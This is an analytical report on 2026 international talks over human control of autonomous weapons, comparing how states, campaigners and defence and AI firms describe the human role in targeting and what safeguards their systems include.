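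But the draft no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wanted this restriction back because such targets are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. It also proposed a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people, which the draft lacked. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations and urged states to adopt it.

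### An argument over word order

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In a new paragraph, he explained that humans exercise control, directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that it will comply with IHL. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate that followed, including why governments thought the word order mattered.

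In the old word order, "human" describes both nouns, but in the new one only the judgement is certainly human. The United Kingdom supported the change because it regards human mechanisms as just one part of the controls a force may need. On this view, a person judges what the law requires and various measures put that judgement into effect, such as a software limit that keeps a munition inside an area, even though nobody operates the limit during the flight. Israel, which counts decisions made as early as the design stage, also approved, because people could easily read the old phrase as a demand for continuing control over the weapon.

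Pakistan replied that only people set the area, duration and target profile, so there was no reason to leave "human" out, and that "control" alone might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway saw even "human judgement and control" as a major concession. It wanted the text to make clear that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts and be able to direct the weapon accordingly, but it was willing to accept the new order if the rest of the package preserved those points.

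The words "provided they determine" caused a more serious dispute. Norway objected that they suggested a decision before activation was enough. It can be, but the duty to take constant care of civilians may require a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that the determination would replace control. A government could satisfy the paragraph by concluding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

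Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered that this was impossible for air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds, and that it contradicted the notion of autonomy. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway took Ireland's words to mean that if the law calls for a judgement at some moment, a person must be able to apply the result at that moment, and not that control must be constant.

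Norway's reading deals with most of Singapore's objection, because the law is unlikely to require another judgement in the seconds before an interception, though it may well require one during a search that lasts for hours. Israel, however, rejected even the chair's milder wording, arguing that it might require a person to make a determination for each specific use.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were mandatory. Israel and Canada treated them as examples from which a force could choose. The ICRC insisted that they were a minimum, and noted that they were already loose, since they set no maximum area or duration for an operation. It accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but said the law does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack.

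The chair's proposal also deleted the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore the limit. Norway called it a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended, since the weapon would need reauthorisation after a set number of strikes. Such a limit would also have partly addressed Article 36's original worry that one approval might come to cover a long series of strikes.

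On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated another revision, without the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have (United Nations). Switzerland considered the revised text the minimum it could build on. Brazil called it a "landing zone" and warned that diluting it further would be untenable.

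### What states adopted

States diluted it further before adopting the report by consensus. The chair gives the adoption date as Friday 4 September, but the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, after he proposed to "stop the clock". The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The adopted clause appears to use the phrase "control and human judgement". Turkey described the text in those words on the last evening, and the chair seems to have used them when he presented the report the following week, although the transcript has "controlling human judgment". Neither added "context-appropriate", so that adjective was probably dropped from the main clause, but the exact wording is unconfirmed. The table compares the three versions where comparison is possible.

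| | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict (chair); IHL only (Human Rights Watch) |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Included | Removed |
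| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not named | Required | Removed |
| Manufacture and transfer of weapons that cannot comply | Restricted | Included | Removed |

Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. The revision of 3 September still included the paragraph on predictability, and the chair had added an explanation of the disputed terms. The paragraph's opponents must therefore have had the terms removed in the last day and a half. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

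The removal of predictability and reliability affects what a commander can know before launch. A duty to make the weapon predictable would have pushed its makers and testers to measure, for example, how often civilian vehicles fool the sensor. The chair says the report still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement may lead to the same tests, but it leaves more room to argue about how much understanding is enough.

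Traceability and explainability matter more after an attack, because investigators who cannot reconstruct why a munition targeted a lorry will find it hard to tell a commander's mistake from a software fault. The report still contains measures on responsibility and accountability, but it no longer requires the weapon to provide the evidence those measures depend on.

Human Rights Watch also reports that states deleted the references to design and development. The December text had asked states to take its prohibitions and measures into account at those stages as well as during use. The text now places less emphasis on the stages when engineers decide what a weapon can recognise and what its operator will see. The report still includes legal reviews of new weapons, which give governments some influence over those decisions.

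The reference to ethics was only a request for "due regard", so removing it took away little that anyone could have enforced. But it left campaigners with no place in the text for their objection on grounds of dignity.

The change in the applicable law may be smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", follows a proposal from the United States that the British delegation found consistent with the convention's preamble. Norway thought it meant much the same as the original, since it would include human rights law where that law applies in war. But the narrower wording excludes policing, and the ICRC had warned that weapons designed to target people may also be used in law enforcement.

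One part of the report may be stricter than American policy. Before the report's adoption, the chair recorded that whether a system counts as one of these weapons depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended (United Nations). A weapon that can attack on its own would count even if doctrine told soldiers to approve each target, whereas the Pentagon also considers how it intends to use the weapon. But the chair drew the same distinction as the American directive between a class of targets and a specific group that the attackers have themselves identified, and it is just as unclear what happens once such a group scatters.

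### Did they agree on the same thing?

Turkey stated for the record how it interpreted the report before joining the consensus. In its view, the references to control and human judgement created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It took the word "must" in the report to reflect only obligations that each state already has. It added that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

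A statement like this does not bind anyone else, but decisions in the talks require consensus, so other states can infer from it what Turkey is likely to block.

Russia welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting a week later and said that human control is important for compliance with the law. But it repeated that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control, and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Such a rule would be very hard to break, because each state would define what the rule required of it.

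Austria argued for the opposite at the same meeting. It said that people must always remain in control of these weapons, and that without legal clarity "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. It wanted the adopted elements to serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol.

Like Turkey, the ICRC regards control over a weapon's effects as something existing law already requires, and it doesn't ask for constant direct control. But the two disagree about what existing law demands. In the ICRC's view, users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of each attack, and the measures in the text are all necessary for an autonomous weapon. The ICRC also wants a future treaty to go beyond existing law, with the additions it proposed in August.

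Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch want additions to the law as well as a different standard for the human role. Docherty asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The final phrase appears to attach it to only one of them, although the chair's proposal explained that human beings exercise the control. Greece said it could accept the new word order because of this explanation.

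### Was "meaningful" only a word?

Some participants saw a broader trend in the choice of words. During the September session, the organisation PEACEMOMO and the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung held a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude people who play only a nominal part in an attack. The adopted phrase can exclude them too, because it refers to judgement, and pressing a button when signalled involves none. Nigeria and Bangladesh still asked for wording that would rule out nominal or merely procedural involvement. That wording would have helped, because a government could claim that an officer who glanced at a screen had exercised judgement, though it could also claim that the officer's control was "meaningful".

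The harder case is an officer who judges an attack carefully before launch but can do nothing if it goes wrong. Under Turkey's and Israel's readings, that judgement could be enough, however long the weapon operates. The word "meaningful" would not have settled the matter, because the main accounts of meaningful human control differ on whether a person must be able to act after launch. Ireland's proposal on the capacity to act would have come much closer to settling it.

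The governments' bargaining supports the view that the substance lay in the measures. Norway was willing to give up its preferred phrase to keep them. China wanted human control to be a core element of the clause, but asked the chair to delete the limits on scale, duration and area and keep only the one on types of target. A text that suited China could therefore have endorsed human control in the strongest terms while restricting commanders very little.

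Dropping the word "meaningful" therefore made little legal difference by itself. The campaigners lost more when the requirements on predictability and reliability were dropped, because those corresponded to the first of Article 36's four elements of meaningful human control. Losing the restriction to military objects was also a larger setback. The word is still useful politically, because a government that promises meaningful control can be asked what it means by "meaningful". The report's phrase, "control and human judgement", is less likely to prompt that question, and Turkey has already put its own interpretation of the phrase on record.

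### The mandate of November 2026

The report recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. By then 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. In August, Stop Killer Robots had counted 66. Before the conference, it, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

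Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations, but the proposal failed (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference instead agreed on two more years of work. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

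Some delegations refused to accept "negotiate" in the mandate, the conference's president told reporters, so the conference chose another verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the verb as "develop". AP quotes it as "elaborate", the word the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also used. "Elaborate" is probably the term in the English mandate, and "develop" may be a translation of its French equivalent.

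The new task goes further than the one from 2023, under which the group had to develop elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. The group now has to produce the instrument itself and recommend what its nature should be. Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The president expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. The campaigners had proposed this two-tier structure.

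Any party can still block a binding protocol in 2028, the same obstacle that stopped the conference from agreeing to "negotiate". ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they say existing law is enough. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

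The report leaves the result of future discussions open, so the experts could use the two years to restore what they lost in September. But they could also lose more, because states that objected to predictability or limits on duration in a text without legal force have even more reason to object to them in one that might be binding.

### The General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty can make far more use of their votes in New York than in Geneva. In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. It is unconfirmed whether the full Assembly has voted on it. Such resolutions do not bind states, and some governments that voted for this one may have wanted negotiations only within the CCW.

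The resolution shows how few governments can hold up the talks. The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, so the supporters could move the work there and avoid the CCW's consensus rule. Russia has called discussing the subject in other forums counterproductive, and the United Kingdom considers the CCW uniquely suited to the work.

After the 2021 conference failed, Stop Killer Robots suggested instead that willing states could first agree on a treaty among themselves and then put pressure on the rest, an approach that had largely worked for antipersonnel mines. Such a treaty could include the ban on targeting people and a demanding standard of human control, because governments that reject them would not be negotiating it. Those governments include some of the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and the treaty would not bind them unless they later joined.

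## What do defence firms say about human control of their products?

When companies design a weapon, they settle much of what human control depends on, including what the software can recognise, what the operator sees and whether an order to stop can reach the weapon. The report that states adopted in Geneva in September 2026 contains little about design and development because delegations removed its references to them. Firms nevertheless often talk about human control in evidence to parliaments, in interviews and on their product web pages.

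Few of these statements use the campaigners' exact phrase, but one from Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, does. In *Autonomy is not intelligence*, a sponsored article on The Independent's website, Tomasi, who manages the company's British arm, writes that meaningful human control "remains crucial". Tomasi says this doesn't require people to operate every function by hand. In this account, automation handles speed, repetition and data, while people provide context, judgement and ethical responsibility "when needed", especially in ambiguous situations. This leaves open how anyone would know that a situation is ambiguous. Software that misidentified a school bus as a troop carrier with high confidence would give the operator no reason to step in.

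BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, uses language close to "meaningful human control". In *Autonomy is changing the shape of future warfare*, an article on the company's website, Waghorn (2026) promises drones that work independently while maintaining "meaningful and context-appropriate human decision-making". The wording combines "meaningful", the campaigners' adjective, with "context-appropriate", the one the British government prefers, and applies both to "decision-making" instead of "control". On a product page, BAE Systems offers "a meaningful level of human decision-making" without specifying the level, and says it works with its customers' ethical panels.

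Other firms refer to a human in the loop, a kill switch, or people teaming with machines. These terms cover very different arrangements, so it is more useful to compare what each firm claims a person will do.

### The software advises and a person approves

Palantir, an American company whose software combines military data and helps armed forces find targets, has given one of the fullest accounts of this arrangement. Its *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) uses the term "human-in-the-loop" and describes the steps of an attack. Software picks out possible targets in satellite images, and a user can have a sensor automatically collect more information about them. The system combines this information with other intelligence, then suggests which available weapons would suit each target. A person decides whether the object is a legitimate target and whether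 the attack would be proportionate. Palantir told the committee that a human makes this final decision and should continue to do so.

The company also argued that automation can improve the decision by shortening the whole process while leaving more time for the human part. Suppose analysts need 50 minutes to search the images and a commander needs 10 minutes to decide. If software cuts the search to 5 minutes, the commander could take 20 minutes and the force would still act in less than half the original time. But commanders could instead choose to cut the decision to 5 minutes and get through six targets in the original hour.

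Palantir set demanding conditions for the human role. Users should be able to question the data behind a recommendation, and the interface might even require them to. It should display the software's level of certainty. Users should also know something about the software's training data and the situations in which it is less accurate. These conditions resemble Article 36's elements of meaningful human control, but they describe how such software should work and are not evidence of how any particular installation works.

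By 2026 Palantir was describing a much shorter path from approval to attack. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) draws on conversations that May between the defence publication Janes and Palantir representatives. Once an operator approves a target, the software can connect the sensor to the weapon automatically. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot then only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

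People still act in both examples, but whether they make the judgement that Palantir described in 2023 depends on what they know. A soldier who can see the target may need only a phone. A pilot who receives a target from someone else may know little about it except that somebody approved it. Horowitz and Scharre's account allows this division of work, but it would be a problem if the soldier relied on the pilot to check for civilians and the pilot assumed that the soldier had already done it.

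Software that coordinates aircraft can follow the same pattern. According to the Lieber Institute, this category includes the Fury's Lattice software, from the American firm Anduril, and Hivemind, from its competitor Shield AI. This is an academic's description of the products, not a promise from either company.

STM, a Turkish manufacturer, made a similar claim about its Kargu, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya described the Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, responded that June, telling Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Pressing the button could mean approving a particular target or starting a search for one, and only in the first case would the operator be deciding who or what to strike.

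### A person can stop the weapon

Anduril makes drones, submarines and uncrewed aircraft. In a 2025 CBS News interview, *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, its founder said that all of the company's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets an operator intervene if needed. Another CBS News page describes the switch as a way to intervene in an emergency. This is a weaker claim than saying that a person must give approval. It puts a person "on the loop", meaning that the weapon can carry on unless that person notices a problem and acts in time.

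In the same interview, Luckey described the Dive XL, a submarine the size of a school bus that can travel 1,000 miles submerged. He said it could spend months on a mission without communicating with anyone, listening for particular signatures and then running, hiding or following. An operator who has no contact with the submarine could not use a kill switch. The mission in his example is surveillance, so nobody loses control over an attack. If a customer armed the vessel, Anduril would need some other safeguard, such as requiring it to make contact and get permission before firing, or disabling its weapons after a set time.

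Luckey also wants one person to command 100 aircraft, which would put fewer American lives at risk than having a pilot in each. If every aircraft reported one possible target an hour, that person would have an average of 36 seconds to consider each report, even with no breaks or other duties. The number of aircraft may matter little while they are flying to an area or searching it, but it matters a great deal if the operator has to notice which of them is about to make a mistake.

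The claim is more convincing for the Roadrunner, Anduril's jet-powered interceptor. It takes off, identifies a hostile drone and strikes it, or lands for reuse if it finds no target. Its targets carry no people, and the operator loses little by stopping an unnecessary interception if the aircraft can return. Debris could still fall on someone, and the software could confuse a friendly drone with a hostile one, but the operator has fewer kinds of error to watch for.

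Palantir recommended manual overrides to the House of Lords committee too, as part of a broader principle that systems should "fail safe". Engineers who follow this principle expect failures and design the system to do as little harm as possible when it fails. Palantir gave the example of a force that fears a nuclear first strike and therefore tunes its software to risk false alarms rather than miss a real attack. A person in the loop can then stop a false alarm from leading to a catastrophe.

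A weapon with a kill switch may attack without approval unless an operator stops it. If the operator is distracted or cut off, the attack goes ahead, whereas a system that needs approval would not attack. A company that advertises a kill switch has therefore left out the most important detail, which is what the weapon does when the operator doesn't respond.

### A person sets the mission and its limits

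BAE Systems has proposed a more detailed version of control through limits that people set in advance. The company's *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), by the technology director Robert Merryweather, begins with an imagined team of drones that has found a target, worked out a route, chosen a drone for the strike and calculated the chance of success. The team then stops, because a person must make the next decision.

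Merryweather divides the software behind this into several layers. One handles nearly instant responses, such as avoiding a collision or obeying an urgent command, and another handles tactics. If a drone picks up an unfamiliar radio transmission, for example, it may move to improve reception while another drone goes to look at the source. A slower layer keeps replanning the mission to balance endurance, sensor coverage and communications. A "governance" layer checks every proposed action against fixed constraints, including the rules of engagement, geographical boundaries and the need for human authorisation. This layer is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same answer, and it does not use AI to make recommendations.

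This is a sensible way to enforce a boundary, because software can compare a drone's position with a line on a map, and engineers can test whether it does so correctly. A rule of engagement is harder to enforce, because it may depend on what an object is. If the rule forbids attacks on ambulances, the governance layer needs other software to identify them. If that software mistakes an ambulance for a permitted target, the governance layer's deterministic check will approve the attack.

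Merryweather compares the drones to a soldier who acts within delegated authority and refers unusual decisions upwards. But the governance layer refers a decision upwards only in circumstances that its designers or users have specified, whereas a soldier can notice a problem that nobody foresaw, such as a funeral procession on a road that intelligence had described as a supply route.

Palantir had warned the House of Lords committee about this kind of language. It argued that terms such as "reasoning", "thinking" and "judging" are not justified for present or foreseeable AI, and advised treating AI as a set of tools that carry out computations. It also wanted regulation to discourage suppliers from describing their products in misleading human terms. BAE's software may be well designed, but the comparison with a soldier should not count as evidence that it is.

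BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* lists limits that are easier to verify. The company's AI controller works only within set parameters, such as a defined surveillance area, and can use only functions a drone already has, such as taking off, searching or hovering. It cannot override or access the drone's basic safety mechanisms, which include geofencing and collision avoidance. The company adds that operators can always see the AI's decision-making, but this helps only if they have time to look and can understand what they see.

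Waghorn argues that jamming can make manually controlled drones useless, so future drones must be able to complete missions when their links are compromised. The missions he mentions include surveillance and logistics, where this raises few problems, but also precision strikes. If a drone loses its link before anyone has approved a target, it can wait, go home or attack under permission that someone gave before launch. If a person had already chosen the target, the drone could finish the attack, as guided weapons have done for decades. Waghorn's promise of meaningful human decision-making is compatible with any of these options, although what the person controls differs greatly between them.

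Tomasi draws the opposite lesson from the same battlefield conditions, treating jamming as a reason to keep people involved. He points out that in Ukraine satellite navigation disappears, communications break down and data contradict each other, and argues that fully autonomous systems are more likely to fail then. Both may be right, because jamming makes it harder to involve a person and riskier not to. A commander could use the drone only where a failure would endanger few civilians, but neither article proposes this.

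Israel Aerospace Industries markets the Harpy, the radar-hunting munition discussed earlier, as an autonomous weapon that users can fire and forget. It advertises the later Harop, which carries a camera, as having an operator in the loop who can choose the target and abort the attack. The company's statements about operators of one product therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

### The customer decides

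Some statements leave the degree of human control to the buyer. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in Britain, told Janes in May 2026 that a human remains in the loop. She added, Rozouvan reports, that the system can adapt to the military's requirements "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. Janes also understood from Palantir's representatives that some European armed forces are ahead of others in automatically connecting sensors to weapons.

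Scully's answer combines the claim that a human in the loop is a fixed feature of the product with the claim that the customer decides how much to automate. These may not both be true, because a fixed feature would limit how much the customer could automate. If the customer sets the limit, the human remains only as long as the customer wants one or the law requires it. As the talks in Geneva showed, governments disagree about whether the law requires a person to approve each strike.

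Luckey defends the customer's authority on principle. Angelo (2026), writing in Fortune during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, reports his view that the government should decide how it uses AI and that companies should not have the power to influence American foreign policy. This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a government but have no say in who runs a defence company. An army could hardly plan a campaign if its suppliers might veto parts of it. The view also suits a company that sells to governments. According to Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026), Anduril has won major American military contracts, including a deal that could reach $20 billion.

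But the customer can only choose among the options that the supplier has built. A ministry may want its officers to see why software ranked one building above another, and find that the product does not show the reasons. Choosing also takes expertise. In 2023 Palantir named the British armed forces' difficulty in recruiting AI specialists as one of its primary concerns. It told the committee that the forces needed their own specialists to commission systems and hold suppliers accountable. If Palantir was right, a customer without this expertise may formally decide how much to automate while relying on the supplier's account of what is safe.

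When a supplier says that the customer decides how much human control to keep, it leaves the question to national policies that, like the American directive, set no required level. The customer can then say that the right amount depends on the context. Neither has committed itself to much unless one of them puts in writing a figure for the area, the duration or the number of strikes.

### Do any firms defend full autonomy?

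Of these companies' leaders, Luckey comes closest to openly defending weapons that attack without further approval. In the CBS News interview, he argued that there is no moral high ground in making a landmine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. In his view, the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, not between smart weapons and no weapons. TechRadar interpreted his argument as a challenge to the orthodoxy that people must always be in the loop for life-and-death decisions.

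Luckey is right that a mine that could reliably recognise a school bus would be better than one that could not. However, a landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, so he is comparing a good autonomous weapon with a very bad one. Many forces could instead use a remotely piloted drone, or a guided missile aimed at a vehicle that a person has identified. To justify removing the person, Luckey would need to show that the autonomous weapon does better than those alternatives, or that they are unavailable, for example because of jamming.

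Ukrainian manufacturers make the strongest version of that second argument. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, told a gathering of arms makers in Kyiv in 2026 that robots might kill his countrymen in 50 years, but the Russians might do so within one. This argument from necessity does not require autonomous weapons to be safe. It explains why a country under attack would accept their risks, but it offers less support to a company that wants to sell them to countries at peace.

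Palantir was far more sceptical in its 2023 submission. It thought weapons designed for one narrow purpose, such as attacking tanks in certain weather and on certain terrain, might be acceptable. Even these would need rigorous testing and might prove unfit for use after years of development. Commanders would also have to accept accountability for every "decision" the weapon made. Palantir doubted that anyone could build an autonomous weapon for general use that would meet society's standards.

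To support this, Palantir pointed to self-driving cars, which Elon Musk had repeatedly and wrongly predicted were about to arrive. The comparison is now dated, since driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. But they mostly stay within areas their operators have mapped and approved, which fits Palantir's larger point that autonomy works best in a constrained domain. In war, there is also an enemy trying to make the system fail.

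Palantir accepted that software might one day make fewer errors than people, but objected that using it would still change the kind of decision involved. A superior can ask an officer why they believed someone was a combatant and hold them responsible for a mistake, whereas with an autonomous weapon the discussion would be about error rates and settings. Palantir thought this would require new forms of oversight and accountability. Campaigners who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds could agree with much of this, although the company also said existing humanitarian law may be a sufficient legal basis for using such weapons.

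When a reporter asked Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, when robots alone would wage wars, he replied "never", according to Axios' *Anduril CEO* (2024). He explained that wars are fought for political ends and to force people to capitulate. That may well be true, but a war can have a human purpose even if nobody approves the individual strikes, so his answer is not the limit on autonomy that it sounds like.

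Each company's position fits what it sells. Palantir earns money from software that prepares decisions for people, so a rule that kept people in the loop would not threaten its main business. Anduril sells vehicles that are valuable partly because they need few operators. Both companies therefore have a financial interest in how much human control is considered enough, though this does not make either argument wrong.

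### Has the wording changed?

The table lists the main American and European statements by date.

| Date | Firm | Wording | What the person does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | BAE Systems (US arm) | "team with machines" | Makes better decisions faster with a machine's help | ASDNews |
| April 2023 | Palantir | "human-in-the-loop" | Takes the final decision | Palantir |
| September 2023 | BAE Systems and QinetiQ | "human decision maker" | Manages crewed and uncrewed aircraft | ASDNews |
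| 2025 | Anduril | "kill switch" | Can intervene | CBS News |
| February 2026 | BAE Systems | "meaningful and context-appropriate human decision-making" | Not specified | Waghorn |
| May 2026 | Palantir | Human in the loop, with adaptable automation | Approves the target; the customer chooses how much else to automate | Rozouvan |
| September 2026 | BAE Systems | "human authorisation" | Sets the mission and decides what lies beyond its limits | BAE Systems |
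| Undated | Quantum Systems | "meaningful human control" | Provides judgement when needed | Tomasi |

BAE's language has moved closer to that of the UN debate. In a release on ASDNews (2018), the head of its American research laboratories presented autonomy as a benefit to the soldiers using it, who would be safer and make better, faster decisions. In September 2023, BAE agreed to work with the British firm QinetiQ on uncrewed aircraft, and ASDNews' *BAE Systems and QinetiQ Collaborate on Autonomous Uncrewed Air Systems* (2023) described mixed fleets that a human decision maker would manage. By 2026, BAE was calling the human decisions "meaningful" and explaining how software would refer some of them to a person.

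BAE Systems' statements are weak evidence of a trend, because they come from different parts of the company and had different purposes. Its American arm still has a web page that defines AI-enabled autonomy as a machine's ability to operate "independent of direct human intervention, but within constraints". An engineer explaining a technology to a technical audience would naturally emphasise independence, while a director writing about trust would emphasise authorisation, even if both were describing the same drone.

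The difference between Palantir's two statements needs similar caution. In 2023 the company gave written evidence to a parliamentary committee examining the dangers of autonomous weapons. Three years later its representatives demonstrated a product to a specialist publication. The first statement was about what should remain human and the second was about what the customer wants to automate, which may reflect the change of audience as much as any change in policy. Still, a committee member who relied on the earlier statement would have had reason to ask about the later one.

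These companies are too few and too selectively chosen to show how common any claim is. BAE is the only one of the world's largest traditional arms makers among them, and most of the statements come from firms in the United States and Western Europe that publish in English. The sample includes no Chinese or Russian manufacturers. It also omits Helsing, a German company whose promises raise the separate question of whether such statements are binding. Firms that have said nothing about human control are also easy to miss, because there is no statement to find. The comparison can show that companies use similar words for different arrangements, and that a single company may do so for different products, but it cannot show that the industry as a whole has adopted the campaigners' language.

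### Are the safeguards real engineering?

The firms' best defence is that oversight requires actual hardware and software, which customers demand and lawyers need. For example, a company would struggle to get an autonomous weapon through the senior review without the interfaces and limits that the American directive requires.

The Lieber Institute article makes this case in more detail. It describes "compliance by design", in which developers turn legal duties into technical safeguards from the start, such as geofences and ways to abort, and document how they did so. The article argues that human oversight at the moment of use cannot fully make up for a design that prevents reliable distinction between military targets and civilians, for example because the sensor images are too poor for even an attentive operator to interpret.

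Shield AI's Hivemind includes runtime assurance, in which independent systems monitor the AI as it flies the aircraft and keep its behaviour within limits engineers set beforehand, even when conditions deteriorate. Hivemind also produces auditable logs. Anduril tests Lattice in simulations, first with software alone and then with real hardware connected, and checks the results in flights that mix live and simulated elements. In February 2026, Collins Aerospace completed a four-hour test flight in which its Sidekick software carried out an operator's commands.

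These are real safeguards, and outsiders could in principle test them. They work best for things a computer can measure, such as whether an aircraft is about to leave its area or come too close to another one. A monitor cannot determine whether a man beside a lorry is a soldier or a mechanic unless other software has already classified him correctly, and it cannot measure whether his death would be proportionate. A test flight in which the aircraft obeys every command shows that a person can direct it, which is necessary for control over an attack, but it does not test the quality of the targeting decision. The Lieber Institute article itself lists sustained operator training and limited transparency during legal reviews among the remaining difficulties.

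Some of the companies have asked for stricter rules. Palantir suggested that weapon reviews should address what it called the "brittleness" of AI. Engineers usually freeze a machine-learning model's parameters after training, so the model does not keep learning in the field and may fail when the surroundings or the data change. Palantir wanted rules that would make developers state the conditions in which a model works, take responsibility for maintaining it long term, and make only claims that others can verify. Such rules would help users of the loitering munition in the earlier example, who need to know how often its sensor misidentifies civilian traffic.

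Shield AI's president, by contrast, urged senators in December 2023 to include "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national-security AI in any legislation (Tseng, 2023, *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*). Such waivers would not necessarily weaken human control, since a general law on AI might contain many requirements that make no sense for a fighter aircraft, and the law of war would still apply. But it is harder to argue that regulation will guarantee the safeguards when a leading supplier wants exemptions from some of it.

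Critics want the obligations to come from a treaty. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), delivered at the UN on 17 June, Privacy International called on states to begin work on a binding instrument that would ban some autonomous weapons and strictly regulate others. It also argued that human rights law already applies to military AI in peace and in war, throughout its life, including its development and use. Privacy International is a campaigning organisation, and its statement argues for regulation without testing any products.

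Its point about development is still relevant to the companies. If legal duties cover only the use of a weapon, a firm can meet its customer's specification and leave those duties to the commander. If they also covered development, someone would have to ask earlier whether the operator's screen shows enough information, or whether one person can supervise 100 aircraft. The companies could reply that their customers already ask these questions in weapon reviews. Some probably do, but few governments publish the results.

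The safeguards are also adjustable, which limits what anyone can infer from their existence. Depending on the user's settings, the geofencing that BAE describes could keep a munition within 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes or within 100 square kilometres for six hours. In both cases, the weapon would operate inside limits set by a person.

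## What happened when AI companies put human control into military contracts?

Defence firms mostly let the customer decide how much human control to keep. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic instead insisted on a limit in its contract with the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War), and the department shut the company out of its supply chain. The same day, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, reached an agreement with the department that requires human control only where the law or the department's own rules already do.

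### How model developers became military suppliers

Both companies make general-purpose AI models, which can summarise intelligence reports or help students with essays. Several developers of such models at first barred military uses, or at least weapons, in their terms. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, but dropped the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, according to New Atlas' *OpenAI, Meta, and Anthropic partner with US military and its allies* (2024). Later that year, Meta opened its Llama models to defence contractors, and days afterwards Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir.

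On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced it would work with Anduril, the drone maker, on defences against aircraft and drones. The companies wanted to improve how Anduril's systems detect, assess and respond to threats in real time, and to reduce the burden on operators. OpenAI said the technology was strictly for defence. Some of its employees raised ethical concerns within hours, and one pointed out that Skynet, the software that nearly destroys humanity in the *Terminator* films, also began in air defence.

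Air defences are among the most automated weapons in service, so a promise of defensive use doesn't establish how much human control remains. New Atlas lists crewed aircraft among the threats the partnership would address, and misidentifying one could kill everyone on board.

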